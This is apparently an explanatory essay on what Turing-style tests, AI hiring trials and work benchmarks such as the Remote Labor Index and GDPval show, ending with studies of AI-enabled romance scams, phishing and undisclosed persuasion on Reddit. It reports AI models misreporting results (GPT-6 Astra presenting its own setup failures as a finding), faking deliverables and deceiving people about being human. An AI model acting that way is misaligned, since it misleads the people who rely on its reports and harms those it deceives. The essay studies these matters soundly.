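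The study of news sources is the part of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument that helps most in interpreting a pass. Two systems may agree on every question in a test and still differ on questions the test left out, and the differences are most likely where the evidence is poor. Other parts of the argument quickly became outdated. The researchers discounted AI proofs of isolated open problems in mathematics as a recombination of known techniques, but AI systems have since solved far more important problems.

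Some of the disagreement is about words. The philosopher Daniel Story noted at Daily Nous that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but later rejects a requirement for physical skills as biased towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog reply, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the title question is yes in one sense and no in another. Someone deciding what to use a model for can avoid this problem by naming the specific ability they mean.

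### How far a pass should move an estimate

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can keep its accounts for a month to the standard it expects of an employee. The company initially puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and then learns that the model has passed a Turing-style test. All the figures in this example are invented, and the pass rates for the expert-judge test are the ones used earlier to show why a failure is weak evidence.

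| Test passed | Chance of a pass if the model can do the accounts | Chance if it can't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, ordinary judges | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Two hours, expert judges | 10% | 1% | 10 | 71% |

In the short test, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a probability of about 27% (0.375 ÷ 1.375). In the expert-judge test, they rise to 2.5, which is a probability of about 71% (2.5 ÷ 3.5).

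A ratio as low as 1.5 is justified if a model's skill at accounts makes little difference to whether it passes. The San Diego results suggest this, because passing with the students was more closely tied to the prompt than to the model. The ratio should still be a little above 1, because a model that can't follow instructions or keep track of a conversation will probably fail at both the test and the job.

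A ratio of 10 needs much more support. The judges would have to set problems that resemble the work, such as finding the error in a set of invoices, and notice when the machine got them wrong. The machine would have to play someone who is expected to know about accounts. If it may play a teenager who has never seen an invoice, the ratio falls back towards 1, however long the test lasts. The ratio also falls if the developers have trained the model on the kind of problem these judges usually set.

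The organisers could estimate the ratio by running the test on models whose bookkeeping they have already checked. Suppose 8 of the 20 models that can do the accounts pass, and 1 of the 20 that can't. The estimated ratio is 40% ÷ 5%, or 8. With so few models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 58, so the company's new estimate could be anything from 22% to 94%. Estimating a ratio of 10 precisely would take far more models.

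If the model passes both tests, the company shouldn't multiply the two ratios to get 15 and an estimate of 79%. That would be correct only if, among models of equal bookkeeping ability, passing one test made passing the other no more likely. A machine that can fool experts for two hours will nearly always fool ordinary people for five minutes, so once the company knows the model has passed the longer test, the shorter one adds almost no information. The company would learn more by giving the model last year's invoices and checking the books it produces.

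## Designing a remote hiring test

A company that wants a model to keep its accounts could put the model through the same selection process it uses for human bookkeepers. This hiring test measures whether an employer would hire the model and keep it on, rather than whether the model can fool a judge.

### From fooling a judge to doing a job

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which machines pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do. In a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, he gave a sample of 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 according to Nilsson (2008). A remote worker could do some of them, such as proofreading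 and computer programming, but not dishwashing or helping a roofer.

Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs, and replied that humans do all of them. But no single human does them all. *What is AGI?* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) suggests a vocational exam for each job, like the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence, but concedes that probably no one person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. An organiser can avoid this problem by testing one job at a time and comparing the machine with people who do that job.

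According to MIRI, Nilsson later refined the test to measure whether machines could do a job, even if nobody has automated it. Employment figures alone can't show this. *Beyond the Turing Test*, on the blog amistrongeryet, points out that employers may keep paying people for work a computer could do as well, because the law requires a licensed person or because they are slow to trust the machine.

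In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that keeps Turing's judge but changes the task. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with an internet connection, a web browser and Zoom, but no webcam. The judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal the tasks beforehand. The subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

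Nilsson's test doesn't require hiding the machine, since an employer who automates a job knows that a machine is doing it. Ng doesn't say whether the judge knows when a subject is a machine. His test could hide this, because human and machine subjects both work through a computer, but the machine doesn't have to be hidden to pass.

An employer who knows that a worker is a machine may be prejudiced against it or too impressed by it. If the employer doesn't know, the machine must seem human as well as do the job, and Ng complains that the old Loebner contests rewarded programs for simulating typing errors. A good compromise is to tell the machine's colleagues what it is, but hide the source of the finished work from the people who grade it.

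### What hiring scores predict about people

Employers' usual methods are only moderately good at choosing people. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of research on the validity of these methods. Validity is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, where 0 means the score is useless and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

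The table compares their estimates with those Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. The figures come from a follow-up by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column converts the newer estimates into the chance that an applicant who scores in the top half would also perform in the top half on the job, assuming that scores and performance follow a bell curve.

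| Selection method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Chance that a top-half scorer is a top-half worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme. A work sample is a piece of the job, such as correcting a set of accounts.

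Much of the drop since 1998 comes from a change in a statistical correction. If a company hires only high scorers, their scores vary less than those of all applicants. This weakens the correlation between scores and job performance, so researchers adjusted the correlation upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the company had almost always chosen by some other method, so those correlations needed little or no adjustment.

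Even among people, top-half workers are only about 1.8 times as likely as bottom-half workers to score in the top half of a structured interview. If an employer hires only the top-scoring tenth, nearly four in five of those hired will be top-half workers. These figures vary between workplaces, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of structured interviews falls below 0.18 in about one setting in ten.

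### Why the prediction may fail for machines

These correlations were measured in people, and many of them depend on abilities that tend to go together in people. Sackett and colleagues cite correlations between general mental ability and job knowledge tests (0.48), work samples (0.38) and structured interviews (0.30). An applicant who explains double-entry bookkeeping well is therefore also more likely than average to learn the company's software quickly, even though no question covered that.

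A job also requires abilities that employers never test because nearly every adult has them, such as remembering on Tuesday what the manager said on Monday. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that tests made for people assume that test-takers share the basic features of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes AI models that lacked some of these features. The models could already write working programs and pass difficult exams, but they solved only about half of a battery of tests of basic human abilities, many of them simple for people. Newer models may do better.

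The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom amistrongeryet quotes, says people instinctively judge someone's general competence from one performance, but that this skill fails with AI programs. A program may be excellent at one task and hopeless at another that seems closely related.

Psychologists distinguish between choosing staff by signs of a trait, such as answers to a personality questionnaire, and choosing them by samples of their work. Sackett and colleagues find that samples work better on average for people. Samples have a further advantage for machines, because a model can answer a questionnaire as a conscientious person would without working conscientiously, whereas a correct set of accounts is correct whether a person or a model prepared it. But a sample is good evidence only about the kind of work it contains. To draw wider conclusions, an employer would have to find out how well the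 score predicts performance among machines.

### Applicants who use AI to deceive employers

Fraudulent applicants show that ordinary hiring can be easy to pass. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes thousands of state-controlled workers who take remote jobs at Western companies, often under stolen identities, and send most of their pay to the North Korean government. The security company CrowdStrike found that such workers used AI to mask their faces on video calls, guide their answers in interviews and pass coding challenges, according to Fortune (2025). Once hired, they used chatbots to help with their messages and daily work, which made it easier to hold several jobs at once.

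Anthropic (2025) found that North Korean workers who couldn't write basic code on their own were passing technical interviews at reputable companies and keeping the jobs. Before, the government had to train such workers for years.

A person behind each of these applicants decides when to consult the model, which answer to use and what to do when something goes wrong. Some of the deception needs no AI. According to the FBI, the workers pay Americans to appear on camera or attend interviews for them, and sometimes pass whole jobs to freelancers in South Asia or West Africa. These frauds are therefore poor evidence that a machine could get hired by itself.

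The known cases are much better evidence about employers than about AI capability. An interviewer may see one person's face, hear answers that a model wrote and review code from somewhere else, and still believe that all three came from one competent applicant. The cases don't show how often this works, since failed attempts rarely make the news. But the organiser of a test can't treat a job offer as proof that the employer examined the applicant closely.

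### Consent before the test starts

To send a machine's application to an employer who doesn't know about the test, the organiser would have to invent a person and, at many companies, forge documents, even if such a test might seem more realistic. The FBI now advises employers to ask for several forms of identification, verify applicants live and keep checking identities after hiring. A covert test would also waste recruiters' time and could make them suspicious of honest applicants with unusual histories.

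The organiser should get the employer's written agreement. One person in the company handles the machine's identity checks, so nobody has to forge papers. The recruiters agree to take part and know that some applicants in the coming months will be machines, but not which ones. The job advertisement tells human applicants about the test and lets them exclude their material from it. The employer also creates an extra place for the machine so that the test doesn't take a job from a human applicant.

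### The application

A successful application shows that the machine can write what recruiters like to read, which is one of the easiest tasks for a language model. A machine has no degree or former employers, so any career history it submitted would be invented and uninformative. The employer loses little by leaving out career history, since years of experience hardly predict performance even among people. The machine can submit examples of its work instead, and the human applicants should do the same.

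The organiser has to make sure that nobody helps the machine choose or edit the examples in its application. If a person picks the best of 20 drafts, the application partly reflects that person's judgment. The machine should produce its examples from the same brief that all applicants receive.

The test should also limit the number of applications. Suppose employers mistakenly invite 2% of unsuitable applicants to the next stage. An unsuitable machine that sends 100 applications then has an 87% chance of at least one invitation, assuming employers decide independently. The FBI reports that the fraudulent workers exploit volume by paying freelancers to apply for as many jobs as possible. A report of a hiring test should give the number of applications as well as offers.

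### The skills test

Anthropic's hiring test is a well-documented case of models matching human applicants. Hume describes it in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. From early 2024, more than 1,000 applicants for jobs making the company's software run faster took the test at home. They had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated AI chip, and could use AI tools. The score seems to have been informative about people. One early applicant scored far above the rest, and soon after joining found a way around a software fault that was blocking a launch.

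By May 2025, more than half the applicants would have done better by giving Claude the whole task. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every applicant within the time limit. Hume, who leads work on software performance at Anthropic, wrote a harder version with a two-hour limit, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed it in under an hour.

At that point Opus 4.5 stopped, having concluded that the chip's memory allowed no further improvement. Most people reach the same conclusion. Hume then told it how fast the program could be made to run, and it found the trick. After two hours it had matched the best human score, about 1,790 steps of the simulated chip. The person with that score had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. In a later two-hour run, with software that let the model use more computing power, Opus 4.5 got down to 1,579 steps. With unlimited time, though, the best human solution was well ahead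 of any Claude model's.

The results are strong evidence that Opus 4.5 could do this kind of exercise in two hours, but much weaker evidence that it could do the job. Hume says the company's performance engineers now spend their time on hard debugging, designing systems, checking that they work correctly and simplifying Claude's code. None of this is easy to test in an afternoon. A high score gives an employer some reason to think a person could learn to do this work, but much less reason to think a model could, because short exercises may be what the model does best.

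Familiar problems also make the test harder to design. Hume tried a replacement exercise based on a difficult problem from real work, but Opus 4.5 solved it, and Hume suspects that it had learnt from many engineers' accounts of similar problems. Opus 4.5 failed on a set of odd puzzles that used a tiny instruction set. Those puzzles helped Anthropic compare people, but they look much less like the job. Someone testing a machine has a different aim and should keep the exercise realistic, even if the machine finds it easy. Using the company's own unpublished work can reduce the advantage of familiarity.

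Hume's remark about the achievable speed contained no code, but it revealed to the model that a solution existed. This kind of help can go unnoticed. In a hiring test, the machine should get no hints that the human applicants don't get. It should also have one attempt and a fixed amount of computing power, and the markers should grade all the solutions without seeing names.

### The interview

An interview shows whether the machine can explain its work and answer questions it hasn't seen. A structured interview works best because the machine and the human applicants answer the same questions and are marked on the same scheme. In an unstructured interview, a pleasant manner can easily decide the result, and the San Diego experiments showed how well a model can produce that manner.

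Interviewers often ask applicants to describe a time when they dealt with a difficult customer or missed a deadline. Sackett and colleagues treat such questions as an indirect way of sampling how someone behaves at work. But a machine without a work history has to make up the incident, so its answer shows how it tells a story rather than how it would behave at work. The interviewer can instead show every applicant the same faulty invoice and an angry email about it, and ask what they would do next. The interviewer can also ask about the exercise from the previous stage, since someone who had secret help will often struggle to explain the solution.

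Nobody may type answers for the machine, restart it after a bad reply or choose between several replies. A supervisor can monitor the machine's connection during the interview. The human applicants need the same supervision.

Interviewers who know that some applicants are machines may spend the interview trying to expose them. They should submit their scores before guessing who was human. The guesses then separately measure how well the machine passed as a person. Speech would give many machines away, so typed interviews are fairer if the job mostly involves writing. A machine that is asked whether it is an AI should tell the truth. The interviewer then records the admission and finishes the questions, and a second interviewer scores the transcript with the admission removed.

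### Probation

Probation, a work trial at the end of the hiring process, provides the strongest evidence. The machine has to learn the company's habits, remember corrections, ask when something is unclear and fix its own mistakes. amistrongeryet argues that short interviews leave this out, because a question like how to change a product plan after a competitor's announcement requires an insider's knowledge. Ng's several days of training and feedback test some of these abilities. A bookkeeper's probation should last at least a month, since many errors appear only when the books are closed.

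Several people who do the job for a living should do the same work on the same terms, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad colleague. Someone then removes names and obvious marks of style from the finished work, and assessors grade it without knowing who produced it.

A manager can easily end up doing part of the machine's job. Anthropic found that in sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A new employee also takes instructions, but usually doesn't need a manager to divide each task into steps. The organiser should give the machine any help a human recruit would get, and log how long that help takes. If the machine's books are as good as a person's but need six extra hours of supervision a week, the organiser should report the extra hours.

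Some steps need a person for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposes giving an AI $100,000 to turn into $1 million on a retail website. A person would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign contracts. A hiring test can also let a person sign where the law requires it, as long as that person doesn't correct the contract too.

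By this stage the machine's colleagues should know what it is, because they will share confidential information with it and rely on its work. Customers and suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment, so the machine should identify itself as an AI when it contacts them. The employer should limit the machine's access to payments and personal data, and record tasks it couldn't do because of those limits separately from its failures.

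At the end of the test, the manager decides whether to keep the machine on, assuming it costs as much as a person. Without that assumption, the manager might keep a poor worker because it is cheap. After one of its own models ran a small shop in its office in 2025, Anthropic applied a similar standard and concluded that it would not hire the model.

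## Whether a hired machine can do the work

A month's probation tests one machine in one job. To cover more kinds of work, researchers run trials that give models freelance projects or typical office tasks and compare the results with a professional's work or standards. Across trials published in 2026, the best model in each did between zero and 74% of the tasks well enough. Much of that spread comes from the choice of tasks and the definition of "well enough".

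### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project has a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The average project took the professional 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

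A model gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, knowing which is which. They decide whether the model's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority verdict counts, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best of six AI systems, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. About 46% of the AI deliverables were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had problems such as corrupt or empty files (some had several faults). One typical failure was a video that ran 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

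Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Anthropic's Fable 5 a rate of 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), Anthropic's Opus 4.8 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, puts the best score in July 2026 at 16.1%. The 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from about 12% to 21%, so the difference between the two reports is too small to matter. Both figures predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the best current model may well do better.

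Part of the rise came from giving the models more time, software and feedback. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first models had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July the models had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the time limit and software had already been improved once, so much of the gain probably came from the newer models themselves.

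The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the human work. It may have spent much less, but when few attempts succeed, the failed ones add a lot to the cost of each accepted project, and someone also has to check them.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time. Nearly every project failed, which makes high agreement easy to reach. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. The researchers also audited every deliverable marked as a success, which is a better safeguard than the agreement rate.

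### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a Turing-style test, because the judges don't know which work came from a machine. Professionals from 44 mostly digital occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished example for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

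For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). Newer models probably score higher, but a widely used version of the test run by Artificial Analysis compares models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how often they match a professional.

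Because ties count in the machine's favour, a machine exactly as good as the professional would score above 50%. If 14% of comparisons ended in a tie, the machine and the professional would each win 43%, and the machine's score would be 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that. Losing a comparison doesn't make the work unusable, since an equally good second professional would also lose 43% of the time.

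As in a three-party test, a judge sees one human answer and one machine answer. But the judge picks the better answer rather than the more human one, so a machine can win by outperforming the person and gains nothing from typing errors or pretended ignorance. The judge can't question either worker and didn't choose the task.

Removing the labels didn't fully hide which work came from a machine. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model might have marked it up or down for that reason. Appearance may also have mattered, since Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting while GPT-5 was more accurate. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear what the organisers did to make experts judge the work as a paying customer would, rather than by its appearance. Experts agreed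 with each other 71% of the time, which left considerable room for personal taste to affect the results.

GDPval's tasks also differ from a job in ways that help the machine. The prompt contains or points to everything the worker needs, and the worker submits the work once, without asking questions or getting feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software, personal data or communication with other people. When they gave models less context, performance fell. Brand and Burnham add that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. A forecast of the early 2025 energy market, for example, is easier to write once the results are on the web.

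### Work at a research organisation

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, has tried to automate its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher gave AI agents three tasks that people had done there, and the agents failed all of them. The group later built a larger collection of tasks, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standard it uses for employees.

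*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too low a text limit, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, which would have misled a manager who read only the conclusion.

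Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The six included the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, so even the best benchmark results didn't guarantee work that met this standard.

The result of zero is partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an organisation drops each task once a model can do it, models will fail whatever is left. A trial meant to measure how much of a job a machine can do should also count the solved tasks.

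### Why the scores differ

The table compares five trials. APEX-Agents, made by the company Mercor, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, draws its tasks from projects lasting several weeks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

| Trial | Average human time | Information supplied | Rule for success | Best result |
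|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Only what is needed | A reasonable client would accept it | 16% (Fable 5) |
| GDPval | 7 hours | Only what is needed | Experts rank it equal to or above a professional's work | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Much more than needed | An AI judge checks a list of facts | 30% (Opus 4.6) |
| AA-Briefcase | Not given | Thousands of scattered files | Meets every criterion | 3% (Fable 5) |
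| Epoch AI | Not given | Worker must gather context | Meets the employee standard | None (six models) |

The evidence suggests that task length is not the main difficulty. Tasks in APEX-Agents take people less than a third as long as those in GDPval, yet in February 2026 the best score on APEX-Agents was less than half the best score on GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as tasks took people longer. Models still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, though they can finish hours of coding in minutes.

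Missing or scattered context is a better explanation for the results. In APEX-Agents, the worker has to find the relevant documents among duplicates and files left over from unrelated projects. In AA-Briefcase, the facts are spread over emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. GDPval's prompts remove the need for most of this searching, although finding out what the task involves is a large part of many jobs.

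The type of file matters as well. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the product is usually an office document. Remote Labor Index projects mostly require drawings, video, sound or 3D models, which current models handle less well than text. The models also have to use substitutes for professional software that won't run on the test computers. Still, skill with a computer isn't enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but none of its work for Epoch was good enough to accept unchanged.

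A model that leads a trial overall can still be weak in one field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, but found it bad at software engineering. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because they expect AI to matter most in a few of them. For an employer, results for the kind of work on offer are more useful than the overall ranking.

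### One project under four rules

In one Remote Labor Index project, a client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of a home. The worker must deliver a clean floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts, and photorealistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom. Such pictures normally come from a 3D model, so that they show the room as it could be built.

GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures. Suppose that the floor plan and furniture layouts were acceptable, and that a checklist covers the plan, the layouts, the picture and a sound 3D model. The work would fail if the checklist required all four items, but it could pass if most of them were enough.

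| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The picture looks as good as the professional's | Pass |
| Share of checklist items met | 75% |
| Every checklist item met | Fail |
| A reasonable client, after opening all the files, would accept the work | Fail |

If the checklist left out the 3D model, GPT-5.5 would score 100%. Mazeika and colleagues gave up detailed checklists because they found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Fable 5 made no such substitution in another project, a new version of an engagement ring, and its ring looked much better than earlier models' rings. It still failed, because a closer look showed crude prongs around the stone.

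The Center for AI Safety measured how much a weaker inspection can inflate scores. It built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate. The judge then passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects (17.9%), while people had passed 15 (6.25%), so at least 28 of the judge's passes were wrong. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for tracking progress, but not for deciding whether to hire a model.

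A capable machine can score very low if a task counts as complete only when every criterion is met. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a machine meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 in only 36% of tasks, or 12% if it meets each criterion 90% of the time. This partly explains how Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria in AA-Briefcase than any other model but completed only 3% of the tasks in full. So strict a rule is fairer when one failure may ruin the work, such as a wrong total in a set of accounts, than when the failure is a clumsy heading that takes a minute to fix.

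### What accepted work adds to a conversational pass

When a client accepts a machine's floor plan, the machine has done the work the client wanted. To predict that it can draw another, the client only has to assume that the next project will be similar. Making that prediction from a conversational test requires the much larger assumption that a machine that sounds like a person can also do what that person does. Prompting the machine to act like a shy teenager can make it sound more human, but a client would still reject an empty file.

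Failures at work are also more informative than failures in conversation, where a judge may identify a machine because it knows too much. A truncated video is bad work, but the fault may lie in the instructions or the tools. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares, and Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated them with a prompt telling the model to check its work. That prompt and some other changes raised its win rate by about five percentage points. An organiser should therefore give a machine the instructions and software that a competent employer would provide before concluding that it can't do a job.

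An AI agent that succeeds on some projects may still be an unreliable worker. Udari Sehwag, one of the researchers behind the Remote Labor Index, told HCAMag in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that "the keyword is reliability," because agents can do parts of a project but mostly can't be relied on to finish it. They do better in areas such as logo design, where evaluators sometimes preferred the AI's version. An employer could therefore use a model for logos now without relying on it for all design work.

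Brand and Burnham expect that even models with very high scores on these trials would change jobs more than replace them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. That is a reasonable conclusion to draw from tests made up of separate, well-defined tasks, but it would be less reliable if models also learnt to find out for themselves what needs doing.

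### What short trials leave out

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to a client or working in a team from the Remote Labor Index, so a perfect score would not show that a machine could do either. It also would not show that the machine improves with practice, as an employer would probably expect a new employee to do. Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly, and by July it had seen little evidence that they learnt from experience (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

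Some newer trials more closely resemble a job. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, where they have to handle changing responsibilities and follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models stayed below 20%. These results suggest the best models can now manage many whole days, at least in a simulation. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* mentions longer experiments with a real café and a real shop, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments can reveal problems that build up slowly, such as unpaid bills or an impatient supplier, but a single café is a small sample.

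It is harder to test how a machine behaves when nobody is checking. In a graded trial, graders inspect every piece of work, while a manager may open only a few of the files. Suppose a machine fakes one deliverable in 20, as GPT-5.5 faked its bathroom picture, and the manager thoroughly checks a random one in ten. After 100 deliverables there will be about five fakes, but only a 39% chance that the manager has caught any of them. To test for this, an organiser should let the machine work for months under ordinary supervision, then inspect a large random sample of the files that nobody opened at the time.

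## What a pass shows about danger

A Turing-style test most directly measures one danger, an AI's ability to pass itself off as human. The obvious use for that skill is fraud. A judge in the test knows that one of the witnesses is a machine, but the target of a fraud usually has no reason to suspect one. Experiments that imitate fraud are therefore better evidence about the risk of fraud than how often a model fools the judges.

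### A week with a false friend

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks, then steer them to a fake investment site. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI could do the befriending. They asked 22 people to spend at least 15 minutes a day chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners for seven days. The participants thought both partners were human, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a person with six hours' training. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment site.

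The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also said they trusted the AI more, and they sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Several called it a good listener or pleasant company.

The model had a lot of help. Other parts of the agent split its replies into short bursts, added typos and delays, summarised each day's chat so the model could refer to it later, and restarted the conversation after a long silence. The prompt contained a life story for the model and an instruction not to reveal that it was an AI.

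The percentages make the comparison with humans look stronger than it is. About ten people obeyed the AI and four obeyed the human, and on an exact test the difference is significant only if everyone who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. The two partners also recommended different apps, with different pretexts. The human partners chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, without a scammer's months of practice. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can keep up a friendship for a week and then get a favour, but it only weakly supports the claim that an AI does this better than a professional criminal.

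After the week ended, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but the participants knew only that one of the two was a machine, which is also what a judge knows in a three-party test. Scored as such a test, the agent's win rate was 9%, far below ELIZA's in San Diego, although it had just spent a week deceiving the same people. Some had become suspicious during the week, but nearly all of them found reasons to dismiss their suspicions. When the agent forgot a participant's name, it allayed suspicion by apologizing for being forgetful.

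A low win rate is no reason to think the risk of fraud is low, because people can miss signs for a week that they recognise as soon as somebody tells them to look.

### Phishing, phone calls and persuasion

Much fraud doesn't depend on seeming human. A phishing message tries to make the reader open a harmful link or give away a password, often by posing as a bank or an employer. Someone who receives a fake delivery notice doesn't ask whether a person wrote it. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them.

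Personal details make such messages more effective. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages with four levels of personal detail. Each extra level raised the odds of a response closer to clicking by about 28%. In 37% of the responses, people said they would open the link, though this figure is less reliable than a count of real clicks. All the messages were AI-written, so the ratings can't show whether a human fraudster would have done better.

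*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a system by Figueiredo and colleagues that makes phone calls using a language model and a synthetic voice. In controlled experiments, ViKing got sensitive information out of people at substantial rates, even though machines still imitate human speech less well than human writing.

A field experiment on AI persuasion caused a scandal. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The researchers told the moderators after the experiment had ended. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments by 33 of the accounts. The AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a background of trauma, in 43% of the comments, and appealed to personal experience it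 couldn't have had in 65%.

Each account reportedly received 6 to 12 of the awards that the forum's users give for changing someone's mind. The comments could therefore persuade people who hadn't agreed to take part, but the awards don't show how well a model would do alone, because the researchers' software wrote 16 replies to each post and had another model pick the best. For some comments, the software also used guesses about the reader's age, sex and politics.

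The comments were more combative than those people usually write on the forum and relied more on outside sources. As with GPT-5's answers in the earlier study of human and AI judges, the differences were in the text, but readers had no particular reason to look for them.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) finds too little evidence to say whether models or people persuade better overall. This doesn't prove that they are equal. Even a machine that is only about as persuasive as a person can do more harm, because it can talk to thousands of people at once.

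### How much fraud involves AI so far

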